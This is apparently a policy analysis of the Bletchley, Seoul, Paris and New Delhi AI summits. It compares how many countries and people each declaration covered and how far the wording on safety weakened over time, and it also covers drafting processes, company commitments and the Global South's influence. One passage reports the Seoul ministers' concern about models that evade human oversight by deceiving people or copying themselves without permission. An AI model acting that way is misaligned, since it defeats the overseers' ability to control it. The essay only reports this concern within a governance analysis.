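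These figures depend on how one counts the European Union, which endorsed all four texts. The Bletchley list names only six of its members. If the EU's endorsement counts for all 27, Bletchley and Seoul each covered 49 UN members, about a quarter of the total. Paris, where every EU member signed separately, covered 57. On this count, most of the apparent growth between Bletchley and Paris disappears.

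The African Union Commission's signature in Paris should not be treated the same way, because the Commission is the African Union's secretariat and there is no sign that African governments voted on the text, whereas EU governments did. Treating it that way would add 47 African states and take Paris to 104 UN members, well ahead of New Delhi, whose text the Commission did not endorse.

The number of African states rose from three at Bletchley to twelve in New Delhi, but the lists as a whole grew almost as fast, so Africa's share rose only from 11 to 13 per cent. African states make up 28 per cent of UN membership. The population represented grew more slowly than the number of states because Nigeria dropped out. Nigeria has 242 million people, about 15 per cent of the continent's population on the UN figures in INED's *All countries*. Egypt and Ethiopia, the largest African countries to join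 in New Delhi, have about 259 million between them. Thirty-nine African states are on none of the four lists, using the 58-country list for Paris.

### Counting people

Worldometer's *Most populous countries* gives each country's share of the world's population in 2026. The 15 largest countries have 64 per cent of it, so adding up the shares of those on a summit's list gives a minimum for the whole list. Eight of the 28 governments on the Bletchley list represent countries in this group: India (17.8 per cent), China (17.0), the United States (4.2), Indonesia (3.5), Nigeria (2.9), Brazil (2.6), Japan (1.5) and the Philippines (1.4). Together these eight countries have 50.9 per cent of the world's people, a majority even without the other 20.

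Seoul's minimum is much lower because China and Brazil were missing. Adding its smaller signatories still leaves it below half of the world's people, since the Bletchley countries without China already held less than half, and Seoul also lost Brazil while gaining only Mexico and New Zealand. Paris passes half once smaller signatories such as Germany, France and South Africa are added. Its list was twice as long as Bletchley's, but its signatories among the 15 largest countries had fewer people in total, because it gained Mexico and lost the United States and the Philippines.

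New Delhi has the highest minimum, 56.5 per cent, less than six points above Bletchley's. The gap somewhat understates the growth, because the minimum leaves out the people of small signatories, and New Delhi has many more of those. Still, a host that wanted to cover as many people as possible would have done better to recruit Pakistan than dozens of small countries. Pakistan, with 259 million people, is the most populous country missing from all four lists, followed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 116 million.

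Political scientists who measure democracy disagree about whether to count states or people. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) prefer to weight countries by population in *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) in Gothenburg. They reason that democracy is rule by the people, so gains in a country as small as the Seychelles do not compensate for losses in one as large as India. Four of the project's five principal investigators object in a commentary printed with the report. They generally prefer to give each country equal weight, because otherwise a few very large countries may drive the result.

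A summit's coverage can reasonably be measured by population or by number of states. Measuring by population gives the consent of India and China more weight than that of a hundred smaller countries, some of which may be badly exposed to decisions taken elsewhere. Although counting states gives Liechtenstein as much weight as India, it is a fair guide to how many governments have accepted the text, since each state decides for itself whether to adopt a norm.

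### Counting democracies

V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, and the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful. A liberal democracy also has checks on the executive and equality before the law. At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies.

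On every list, democracies outnumber autocracies by roughly two to one, although slightly fewer than half of the world's countries are democracies. The table applies the 2025 classes to all four lists, so the columns differ only because different countries signed. The ranges allow for different classifications of Armenia in Paris, and of Albania, Armenia, Fiji, the Gambia and Mauritius in New Delhi. The index does not cover Liechtenstein, Monaco or the Vatican.

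This count comes closest to Buchanan and Keohane's test of democratic consent, and it is also the one on which New Delhi does best. Even by the lower estimate, almost two thirds of the world's democracies endorsed the Indian text, three times as many as endorsed Bletchley's. Commentary on New Delhi has focused on Russia, Iran and Myanmar, but India also brought in Botswana, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Peru, Colombia and other democracies that no earlier host had on its list.

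The result changes again when the people a list covers are grouped by type of government. According to UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), India and China hold about 35 per cent of the world's population, and V-Dem classes both as autocracies. All the world's democracies together hold 26 per cent. Most of the people covered by any list that includes both India and China therefore live in autocracies, however many democracies have signed.

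India holds contested multiparty elections, and many readers will dispute its classification as a non-democracy. Counting it as a democracy would barely change the Bletchley split, from 18–10 to 19–9, but would raise the share of the world's population living in listed democracies by almost 18 percentage points. V-Dem also treats some countries as a grey zone, close enough to the line that measurement error might have put them on the wrong side. Kenya and Nigeria are just above it and Indonesia just below, so the Bletchley split could be anything from 16–12 to 19–9. V-Dem's four principal investigators go further and call the breakpoints arbitrary. None of this changes the finding that democracies are in the majority on each list, but it does make small differences between the lists unreliable.

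### Counting the countries that build the models

Judged by where the leading AI developers are based, the Paris list was the least complete of the four. Of the ten companies and labs that joined the leaders' session at Bletchley, only Mistral AI comes from a country on the Paris list. The Seoul ministers' statement included the United States but not China, while the Bletchley and New Delhi lists included both.

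On this measure, almost none of the growth in the lists matters, because adding a country such as Bhutan or Bolivia does not extend a list's coverage to any more frontier developers. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group appointed by the Secretary-General, noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country (it presumably did not count China as one).

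Whether that is a defect depends on what the text is for. If it is meant to get dangerous models tested, no number of other signatures can replace the American one. A text meant to spread access to AI needs the agreement of the countries that lack it, and for that purpose their absence from Bletchley was the bigger gap. Bletchley's critics and defenders could agree on the facts and still disagree about the summit, because the critics counted states and regions while the defenders counted people and developers.

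### What the counts leave out

All of these measures treat a government's signature as if it represented everyone in the country. That is doubtful for an autocracy and only roughly true for a democracy. The measures include about 349 million Americans for Seoul, exclude them for Paris nine months later and include them again for New Delhi, but there is no reason to think that Americans' opinions about AI changed in the same way.

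A signature also doesn't show that a government helped shape the text. A revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, among the documents of the Council of the European Union, has placeholders ("1- A", "2- B", "3- C") where the names would go, but its conclusion already matches the published version word for word. Governments that saw such a draft could perhaps still ask for changes elsewhere in the text. The four that joined after publication could only accept the declaration as it stood, yet they count the same in the table as India, which ran the negotiations.

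A country's absence from a list is even harder to interpret. Its government may have been excluded, may have refused to join, or may have lacked the staff or money to follow the process. A lack of staff or money doesn't count directly against the host or the text, though a host that cared about coverage could help, for instance by circulating drafts earlier or paying for travel. For most of the 96 UN members on no list, published sources don't show which explanation applies, so it would be wrong to describe all of them as excluded.

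### The UN's figure of 118 countries

The best-known figure on this subject has some of the same limits. The UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries (61 per cent of UN members), mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

The seven initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. The last two are summit texts, so the figure can't serve as an independent benchmark for them. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, no country outside the G7 could be party to all seven. The sample also left out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two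 General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so a country counted as "party to none" may still have had a part in an international text on AI.

The figure is also out of date, since it predates the Paris and New Delhi summits. In 2024 at most 75 UN members were party to any of the seven initiatives. Now 97 are on at least one summit list, so at least 22 of the 118 must have endorsed a summit text since then. That leaves at most 96 outside both the seven initiatives and the summits, and probably fewer, because some countries on no summit list will have joined one of the other initiatives.

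IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release that drew a larger conclusion, warning that AI's effects risk being imposed on "most people without their having any say". The count of 118 does not support this, because it is a count of states rather than people. None of the 118 was on the Bletchley list, and the 28 countries on that list have more than half of the world's people, so the 118 must have less than half. The warning may still be right. The press release also complained that a few multinational companies control the technology's development, and people whose government endorsed a declaration may have no more say over those companies than anyone else.

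## Did the agreements say less as more countries signed?

Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 28 for the Bletchley Declaration, but the New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk" or "harm". Governments went further on dangerous models in Seoul than they had at Bletchley, and began to retreat only in Paris.

| | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
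|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models; bias; deceptive content | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Digital divides; market concentration; threats to information integrity | Growing demands on energy and natural resources |
| Duties of developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | "Particular responsibility" for safety | None | None |
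| Human rights | Protection "needs to be addressed" | Reference to human rights law | AI should be "human rights based" | Not mentioned |
| Next steps | Joint research on risks; another summit in 2024 | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | UN dialogue and scientific panel; observatories on jobs and energy | Continued cooperation, with no dates |
| Typical verbs | "Affirm", "resolve" | "Recognize", "plan" | "Recognize", "note" | "Recognize", "take note" |

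### What the governments promised

In the declaration published by the UK Government, the governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They set an agenda for research and national policy, but it included no dates other than that of the next meeting.

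The ministers in Seoul were more precise. In their statement, which the Australian Government reproduces, they described what could make a model's risks severe: it might meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage such risks. They also planned to work out thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be severe if nobody took measures against it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the most specific plan that governments made at any of the four summits, but the Paris statement, issued within nine months, does not mention thresholds.

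However, the copy of the Paris statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website records a new platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. The signatories also recommitted themselves to a UN scientific panel, which now has 40 members, though Paris deserves only part of the credit because the promise came from the UN's Global Digital Compact. The signatories wrote three sentences on safety, praising the earlier summits and promising to keep addressing risks to information integrity.

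The New Delhi declaration covers seven subjects. Under most of them the endorsers "take note" of something voluntary, such as a charter on access to AI or a collection of successful uses. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without agreeing to do what it recommends. A word search of the copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs and of the three earlier texts gives these counts:

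| Word or phrase | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safety" | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "human rights" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. They seem to include the word "safe", and they use the leaders' declaration for Seoul, so their count falls at every summit. With the Seoul ministers' statement, the count rises at Seoul before it falls.

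Counting words is a crude method. The Seoul ministers' statement is the longest of the four texts, which accounts for some of its lead, and a government can write about dangerous models without using the word "safety". But the New Delhi text also contains nothing on misuse, weapons or human oversight. Its closest passage recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and adds that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

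Some press reports made the declaration sound stronger than it is. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) describes the declaration's tone as cautious on dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither. Fortune lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the words "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in it.

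### What the companies promised

The companies' promises changed in much the same way. In Seoul, 16 firms made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists nine American firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), along with Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement the day after Zhipu joined the commitments.

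Each firm agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the firm would keep its models below them. Each firm promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. But each set its own thresholds, could change its approach if it explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details.

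The companies only partly kept their promise to publish safety policies. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories, but Zhipu, another of the 16, was not on the list. It is much harder to tell whether the companies have kept the more important promise, to hold back a dangerous model, because each company decides where the threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it.

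Nobody seems to have published a complete list of the firms behind the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen. The technology minister called twelve people to the stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven firms. Seven of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already made the Seoul commitments. The other four are the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the eleven is Chinese.

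These firms promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can see the effects on jobs and skills. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that they also promised to improve the testing of AI in underrepresented languages and cultures, while "preserving flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". The findings are due by the next summit, in 2027, so it is too early to say whether the firms have kept their promises.

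Both promises are useful, and the ministers in Seoul had asked for testing that takes account of linguistic diversity. But neither promise would require a firm to withhold a model, and at least one firm was already doing part of what it promised. Transformer reported before the summit that Anthropic published the kind of usage data the organisers wanted. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of it reached the official outcome.

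### Why breadth might cost depth

*The Politics of International Fisheries Management*, a 1980 study of the north-east Atlantic by the political scientist Arild Underdal, offers one explanation for why agreements among many countries tend to be weak. If a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties judge it purely on its merits, they will get only what the least enthusiastic of them accepts. But a reluctant state may accept more if the others offer it something on another subject.

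George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in two papers. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) defines an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States may comply perfectly with a shallow agreement simply because it requires nothing new. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) argues that a group that starts with its keenest members and admits others later will cooperate more deeply than one that starts with everybody, because reluctant founders can hold back every later decision.

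In a hypothetical example, five states consider texts graded from 0, which requires nothing, to 10. Each state will accept any text up to its own limit: 10 for A, 8 for B, 6 for C, 4 for D and 1 for E.

| Strength of the text | States that accept it | Strength × number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 10 |
| 8 | A, B | 16 |
| 6 | A, B, C | 18 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 16 |
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |

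If all five states must accept the text, its strength is 1 and the total is 5. If states may decline to sign, the host can write a text of strength 6, lose D and E, and reach a total of 18 with the other three. Downs and his co-authors would advise the host to start with those three and admit D once it will accept a text of strength 6. These totals weight every state equally, which is often wrong. If E is home to most of the leading AI developers, a text of strength 6 without E may do less about dangerous models than a text of strength 1 with it.

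Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If each state instead takes on the duty it is willing to bear, all five can sign, for a total of 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 29, and E's weak promise does not weaken A's. This works only if the duty A will accept does not depend on what E does. A government that fears losing its AI industry to a laxer neighbour may refuse strict duties unless the neighbour accepts them too, which would bring back the trade-off.

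To some extent, the summits have already let countries take on different duties. In New Delhi, all 92 endorsers took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, but by Singh and colleagues' count only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself. Lucia Velasco and her co-authors' proposal would go further, with a core group working on the safety of advanced models and a broader track exploring how AI can serve the public interest. In Gilligan's terms, a country such as Rwanda could then join the broader track without weakening what the core group agrees on testing.

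### Does the theory fit the summits?

The change from Paris to New Delhi best fits the pattern of agreements saying less as more countries signed. The Paris signatories kept a commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and prominent language on inclusion. The United States disliked both and did not sign. The New Delhi text had no such commitment and its initiatives were voluntary, and the United States endorsed it. Seoul also fits, but less clearly. China had endorsed the Bletchley text, and it attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the ministers' statement, which was more specific. Nobody has published China's reason.

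None of the summits required unanimity, so a government that disliked the text could decline to sign. In terms of the example, each host could write a 6 and lose E. A reluctant government has a veto only if the host is unwilling to proceed without its signature. India came close to this when it delayed a finished text to collect more signatures.

The two Seoul texts are evidence against a simple link between how many countries signed and how much a text said. The ministers' statement had more than twice as many endorsers as the leaders' declaration of the day before, and it is more detailed about danger. The leaders recognised that developers of frontier AI have a "particular responsibility" but, unlike the ministers, did not mention weapons, deception or thresholds. This may only be because leaders often leave detail to ministers. Still, the larger group was able to agree on a more specific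 text, with the same hosts and the same American administration.

Paris fits the theory least well. The French hosts cut back the language on safety and still lost the support of two governments, one of which complained that the text did too little on national security. They also didn't need the cuts to attract most of the others. Of the 58 countries on the Paris list, 23 had by then endorsed the Bletchley Declaration themselves, including New Zealand, and another 21 are members of the EU, which had also endorsed it. That leaves at most 14 countries that had not already endorsed language that strong, either themselves or through the EU.

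The example with five states treats ambition as a single scale, but governments at the summits wanted different things on different subjects. Britain wanted more on security, the United States wanted less on global governance, and many developing countries wanted more on access to computing power. A host can weaken a text on one of these subjects while strengthening it on another. No published document shows who asked for the phrase "human rights" to be left out at New Delhi, though the obvious candidates are Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia, which first appeared on the list there. China had accepted the phrase at Bletchley and in Paris.

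These differences may also matter little in practice. All four texts are shallow by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition, because they oblige hardly any government to do something it would not have done anyway. The wording shows what governments were willing to say together, and it can become much weaker without any change in what they do.

### Other explanations for the weaker texts

The new American administration would presumably have rejected global governance of AI at a summit of any size. On this view, how much an agreement said depended mainly on which government was the least ambitious, and little on how many others attended.

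The disappearance of the word "safety" also suggests American, and perhaps British, influence. Singh and colleagues note that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and that the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. India's working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Before the summit, Transformer reported that the group was also preparing a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration mentions no such framework, only a voluntary "guidance note". These changes look like concessions to the two governments that refused to sign in Paris, although the drafts that would prove it are not public.

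The American government seems to object to making safety promises internationally, since it has accepted some at home. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment in September 2026 that focuses on independent audits and internal controls.

The hosts' priorities probably explain more of the change in Paris than the number of countries does. Emmanuel Macron wanted investment, his summit envoy had dismissed catastrophic risks, and the draft of January 2025 already used a weaker verb for the earlier safety commitments. India also set its priorities before the bargaining. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, told Transformer that India wanted to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to project itself "as the service provider for AI for the whole world",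 and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. He said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but also that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". A host with those goals would have written less about danger even if it had invited only a few countries.

The AI Now Institute favours industry pressure as the explanation. Amba Kak called the New Delhi agenda "AI-industry approved" and dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". The text partly supports her, because it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and asks nothing of developers. India also had a reason not to burden investors, since it expected more than $200 billion of AI investment over two years, much of it from its own conglomerates. Some policymakers told Fortune that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

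But the companies had accepted more than this elsewhere. Seven of the firms in New Delhi had promised in Seoul to withhold models they could not make safe enough, and several agreed to the White House's plan for audits seven months later. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports a further set of ten principles in December 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others. These promises show that a text could have contained more on safety without losing the industry's approval. They do not refute Kak's suspicion, because they are all voluntary and companies may prefer them to laws.

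The Asia Group explains New Delhi's long list of signatories more simply, saying that non-binding frameworks lowered the barriers to joining. They may well have, but every summit's text was non-binding, so this cannot explain why more governments signed in New Delhi than at the other three summits.

Seoul shows that a wider group does not always produce a vaguer text, but four summits are too few to show how much of the New Delhi text's vagueness came from the number of endorsers. The host, the theme and the American administration also changed between Seoul and New Delhi, and any of these changes could have weakened the text. Successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each cut, would be better evidence than a fifth summit.

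### A loss of purpose or a correction?

People who valued Bletchley for its focus see the change of subject as a loss. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises international discussions on AI safety, told Transformer before New Delhi that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would have told India to push one or perhaps two things, not seven. His case is stronger because, as Transformer reported, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Amnesty International also criticised the summit, calling it "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

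Singh and colleagues see the change as a correction. They argue that the leading developers of frontier models should not define the whole conversation, and that New Delhi made development a legitimate organising principle for cooperation on AI, where earlier summits had treated it as something to take up after safety. Carnegie India advised one of the New Delhi summit's working groups, so it was assessing a process it had taken part in. Still, Bletchley offered little help with real problems such as hospitals that cannot use AI in the local language. Some people who work on safety accept part of the criticism. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the field had not done a good job of bringing in the Global South, "which is a flaw".

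The case for a correction is a reason to add development to the agenda, but not to remove safety from it. The ministers' statement in Seoul had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity together, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed it. Poorer countries also care about safety. The Asia Group reports that 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere used the New Delhi summit to launch a network for safety research suited to developing countries.

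The declaration is also weak on development. Fortune points out that it sidesteps the concentration of computing power, data and expertise, although the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion global fund on AI in his opening remarks. The endorsers recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", but did not mention the fund or promise any money.

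## Did a place at the summit bring a say in the result?

The closing texts of the Paris and New Delhi summits were nearly complete before the leaders arrived, so attending gave hardly anyone a say in the wording. Any influence governments and organisations had came during the preparations, which the host ran.

Each host has chosen the guests, dates, theme and sessions, and has led the drafting. Komaitis and Hickock (2025) observe in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* that every summit has had its own structure, tone and priorities. Some of the hosts' choices excluded people before the summits began. Britain did not invite trade unions and limited the talks on testing to ten countries and the EU, and India chose a week that clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

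Writing the first draft gives the host an advantage, because a passage stays in unless somebody objects, and anyone who wants to add a subject must persuade the host. The New Delhi declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto and groups its contents under seven "chakras", India's name for the summit's themes. The guests probably would not have proposed that arrangement, but they had little reason to oppose it.

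A host still needs other people's cooperation, and the AI Now Institute describes each summit as a tussle between the host country's ambitions and the AI industry. The United States had leverage over India because India badly wanted its signature. A small developing country had less, because India could reach its hoped-for total of 80 signatures without it, and a campaign group had no signature to withhold.

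### How did the Paris text take shape?

An early draft of the Paris summit agreement, seen by Hersey, included a promise to monitor earlier commitments, but the promise was gone from the 30 January 2025 version that Transformer published. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the drafts had also become weaker on human rights, job protection and the environment. They gave more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

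EU governments then had to approve the EU's endorsement. According to the Council of the European Union, where those governments meet, they began a written vote on 5 February. The Council extended the deadline twice, and all the governments had voted in favour by 7.09 pm the next day.

The text in the Council of the European Union's note of 7 February differs from the draft of 30 January in only two places. It adds the footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, and it replaces the draft's mention of efforts in other international forums with a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance".

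The Paris text barely changed in the week before EU governments approved it. After that, France had good reason to leave it alone, since any substantive change would probably have meant asking all 27 governments again. Vice President Vance spoke in Paris five days after the vote, and by then it was very late to negotiate the wording.

Nobody has publicly identified who asked for the earlier cuts. The French organisers, who had shown little interest in frontier risks, are more likely to have done so than the Trump administration, which had been in office for only ten days by 30 January.

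Italy voted in favour but put off deciding whether to join the new platform for public-interest AI, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". The text it had just approved described the platform as already launched. If a G7 government with a vote knew so little about one of the text's main initiatives, governments with smaller staffs and no vote probably knew no more.

### How did the New Delhi text take shape?

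The EU's formal involvement in the New Delhi declaration began only a month before the summit. On 15 January 2026, officials circulated a notice about a possible declaration, the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), for a meeting on 22 January. EU governments received a complete text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February.

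On 13 February, EU officials circulated a draft of the New Delhi declaration for approval, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Apart from the draft's blanks for the endorsing countries, the final declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs and the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is almost identical.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
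|---|---|---|
| Known from earlier stages | A promise of "clear monitoring" of voluntary commitments | A proposal for an "AI Safety Commons" |
| Earliest full draft now public | 30 January | 10 February, marked "revised" |
| EU governments | Approved the text on 6 February | Received the text for approval on 13 February |
| Summit | 10–11 February | Leaders met on 19 February |
| Known changes after the full draft | One sentence and a footnote | Almost none |

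The draft of 10 February is marked "revised", so an earlier version existed, but nobody seems to have published it. The best account of what changed comes from DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on government policy. Its *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators renamed the proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, the "Trusted AI Commons". It also notes that "inclusivity", a central theme of Narendra Modi's speech to the summit, does not appear in the declaration.

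DGA Group attributes the softening to "external pressure" without naming anyone. The United States seems the most likely source, given its reported objections in Paris, but Britain had also moved away from the word "safety", and it is impossible to be sure without the earlier draft. The pressure came before the summit opened, because the draft of 10 February already has the new name and lacks "inclusivity".

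DGA Group says the EU reportedly withheld support for some of India's initiatives because it thought they duplicated UN mechanisms. The EU could still endorse the declaration, which only takes note of most of those initiatives.

Hardly anyone outside government could follow this. The cover of the February draft restricts it to "a specific community of recipients". As the summit was closing, Time reported that few details of the declaration were available, although EU governments had already had the full text for ten days. Many of the people debating AI governance in New Delhi that week had presumably not seen the declaration their governments were about to endorse.

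### What did India change as host?

India helped prepare the Paris summit before hosting its own. Abhishek Singh, later a lead organiser in New Delhi, co-chaired the Paris working group on AI governance with the French diplomat Henri Verdier. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance thought India also used Paris to present its public digital infrastructure as a model, while "indirectly positioning themselves as representative of the Global South", according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). The AI Now Institute (2026) traces that ambition to India's 2023 G20 presidency, which many people credited with strengthening the country's role as a bridge between rich and poor countries.

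As host, India made access and adoption the subject of the whole summit. Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South* contrasts the New Delhi summit's focus on the spread of AI with recent debates about breakthroughs in frontier models. ISAS, a research institute on South Asia in Singapore, reads India's talk of "democratisation" both as a way to present AI as a means of development and as a hedge against rules written mainly by advanced economies, since a summit about affordable computing is less likely to end in restrictions.

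India also involved more governments in the preparations. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, says over 100 countries took part in seven working groups, one for each theme. The groups produced, among other things, a collection of successful AI projects, a network of scientific institutions and a handbook on training workers.

Governments, however, settled their commitments outside the working groups. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises an argument by Marília Maciel, who writes on digital governance, that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives rather than in strong political commitments. A country could therefore help write a handbook without influencing whether the declaration promised money for the training.

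The New Delhi declaration was less explicit about the needs of developing countries than the Paris statement, even though its host was from the Global South. The Paris statement stressed the need to "assist developing countries in artificial intelligence capacity-building" and acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy. The New Delhi declaration does not use the phrases "developing countries" or "Global South", and it names no regional or UN agreement. This compares only the wording, however, and the New Delhi declaration has more on affordable access.

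*Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) defends the approach in Organiser, a Hindu nationalist weekly sympathetic to India's government. It argues that shifting the focus from potential harms to potential benefits made the text broad enough for both the United States and China to accept. That is plausible for the United States, which had rejected a text with more on inclusion and the UN, but less convincing for China, which had already endorsed texts on harms at Bletchley and on the UN's role in Paris.

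### What did other developing countries obtain?

*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, by the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, credits the summit's declaration with wider support from a more representative group of countries, but finds the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". The declaration offers little on how countries short of infrastructure, computing power or capital could obtain them. Research ICT Africa also regrets that no new coalition of middle powers came out of New Delhi, whereas Paris had produced a coalition on AI's environmental impact and the first two summits had led to safety institutes.

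Twelve countries, including Estonia and Tajikistan, had their own pavilions at the exhibition, while African countries shared one, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026). Sharing may have been a sensible way to save money, but it also suggests that few African governments could afford their own pavilion.

Brazil is the best test of whether a large developing country could shape the result, because its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said publicly what he wanted. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports that he told the summit on 19 February that the UN should lead global governance of AI. Brazil also co-chaired the working group on security with Japan.

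*How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) points out that the declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. It calls instead for "international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement". Lula's speech came nine days after the draft that left out the UN, though Brazilian diplomats may have argued for the UN earlier. *Global AI Governance*, by the Brazilian digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, adds that the declaration does not acknowledge the work of the group that Brazil co-chaired. That complaint is a little too strong, because the declaration recognises the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note, both on the group's subject.

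Brazil endorsed the declaration anyway. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, writes in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that Lula was reluctant because the declaration didn't mention multilateralism or the UN, and that Brazil agreed only at the last minute. Görgen gives no source for this, and Dias relies on Görgen's account, so the two count as one report. But the account fits Lula's speech, and Brazil had a good reason not to embarrass its host. During the same visit, Brazil and India agreed to cooperate on critical minerals and digital technology and set a target of $20 billion in trade over five years.

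Brazil thus got much of what it wanted from India but little from the summit. *AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, likewise counts agreements between developing countries among the summit's more important results. It also views the declaration more favourably than Görgen does, welcoming its references to "multilateral processes under way". However, the nearest passage in the declaration is a phrase about complementing "existing international and other initiatives", which could mean almost anything.

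### Does India speak for the Global South?

India shares many problems with other developing countries, such as the cost of computing power and the poor performance of AI in local languages. It made these problems central to a summit for the first time. But no group of developing countries had chosen India to represent them, so its claim to speak for them depends on how well its priorities matched theirs.

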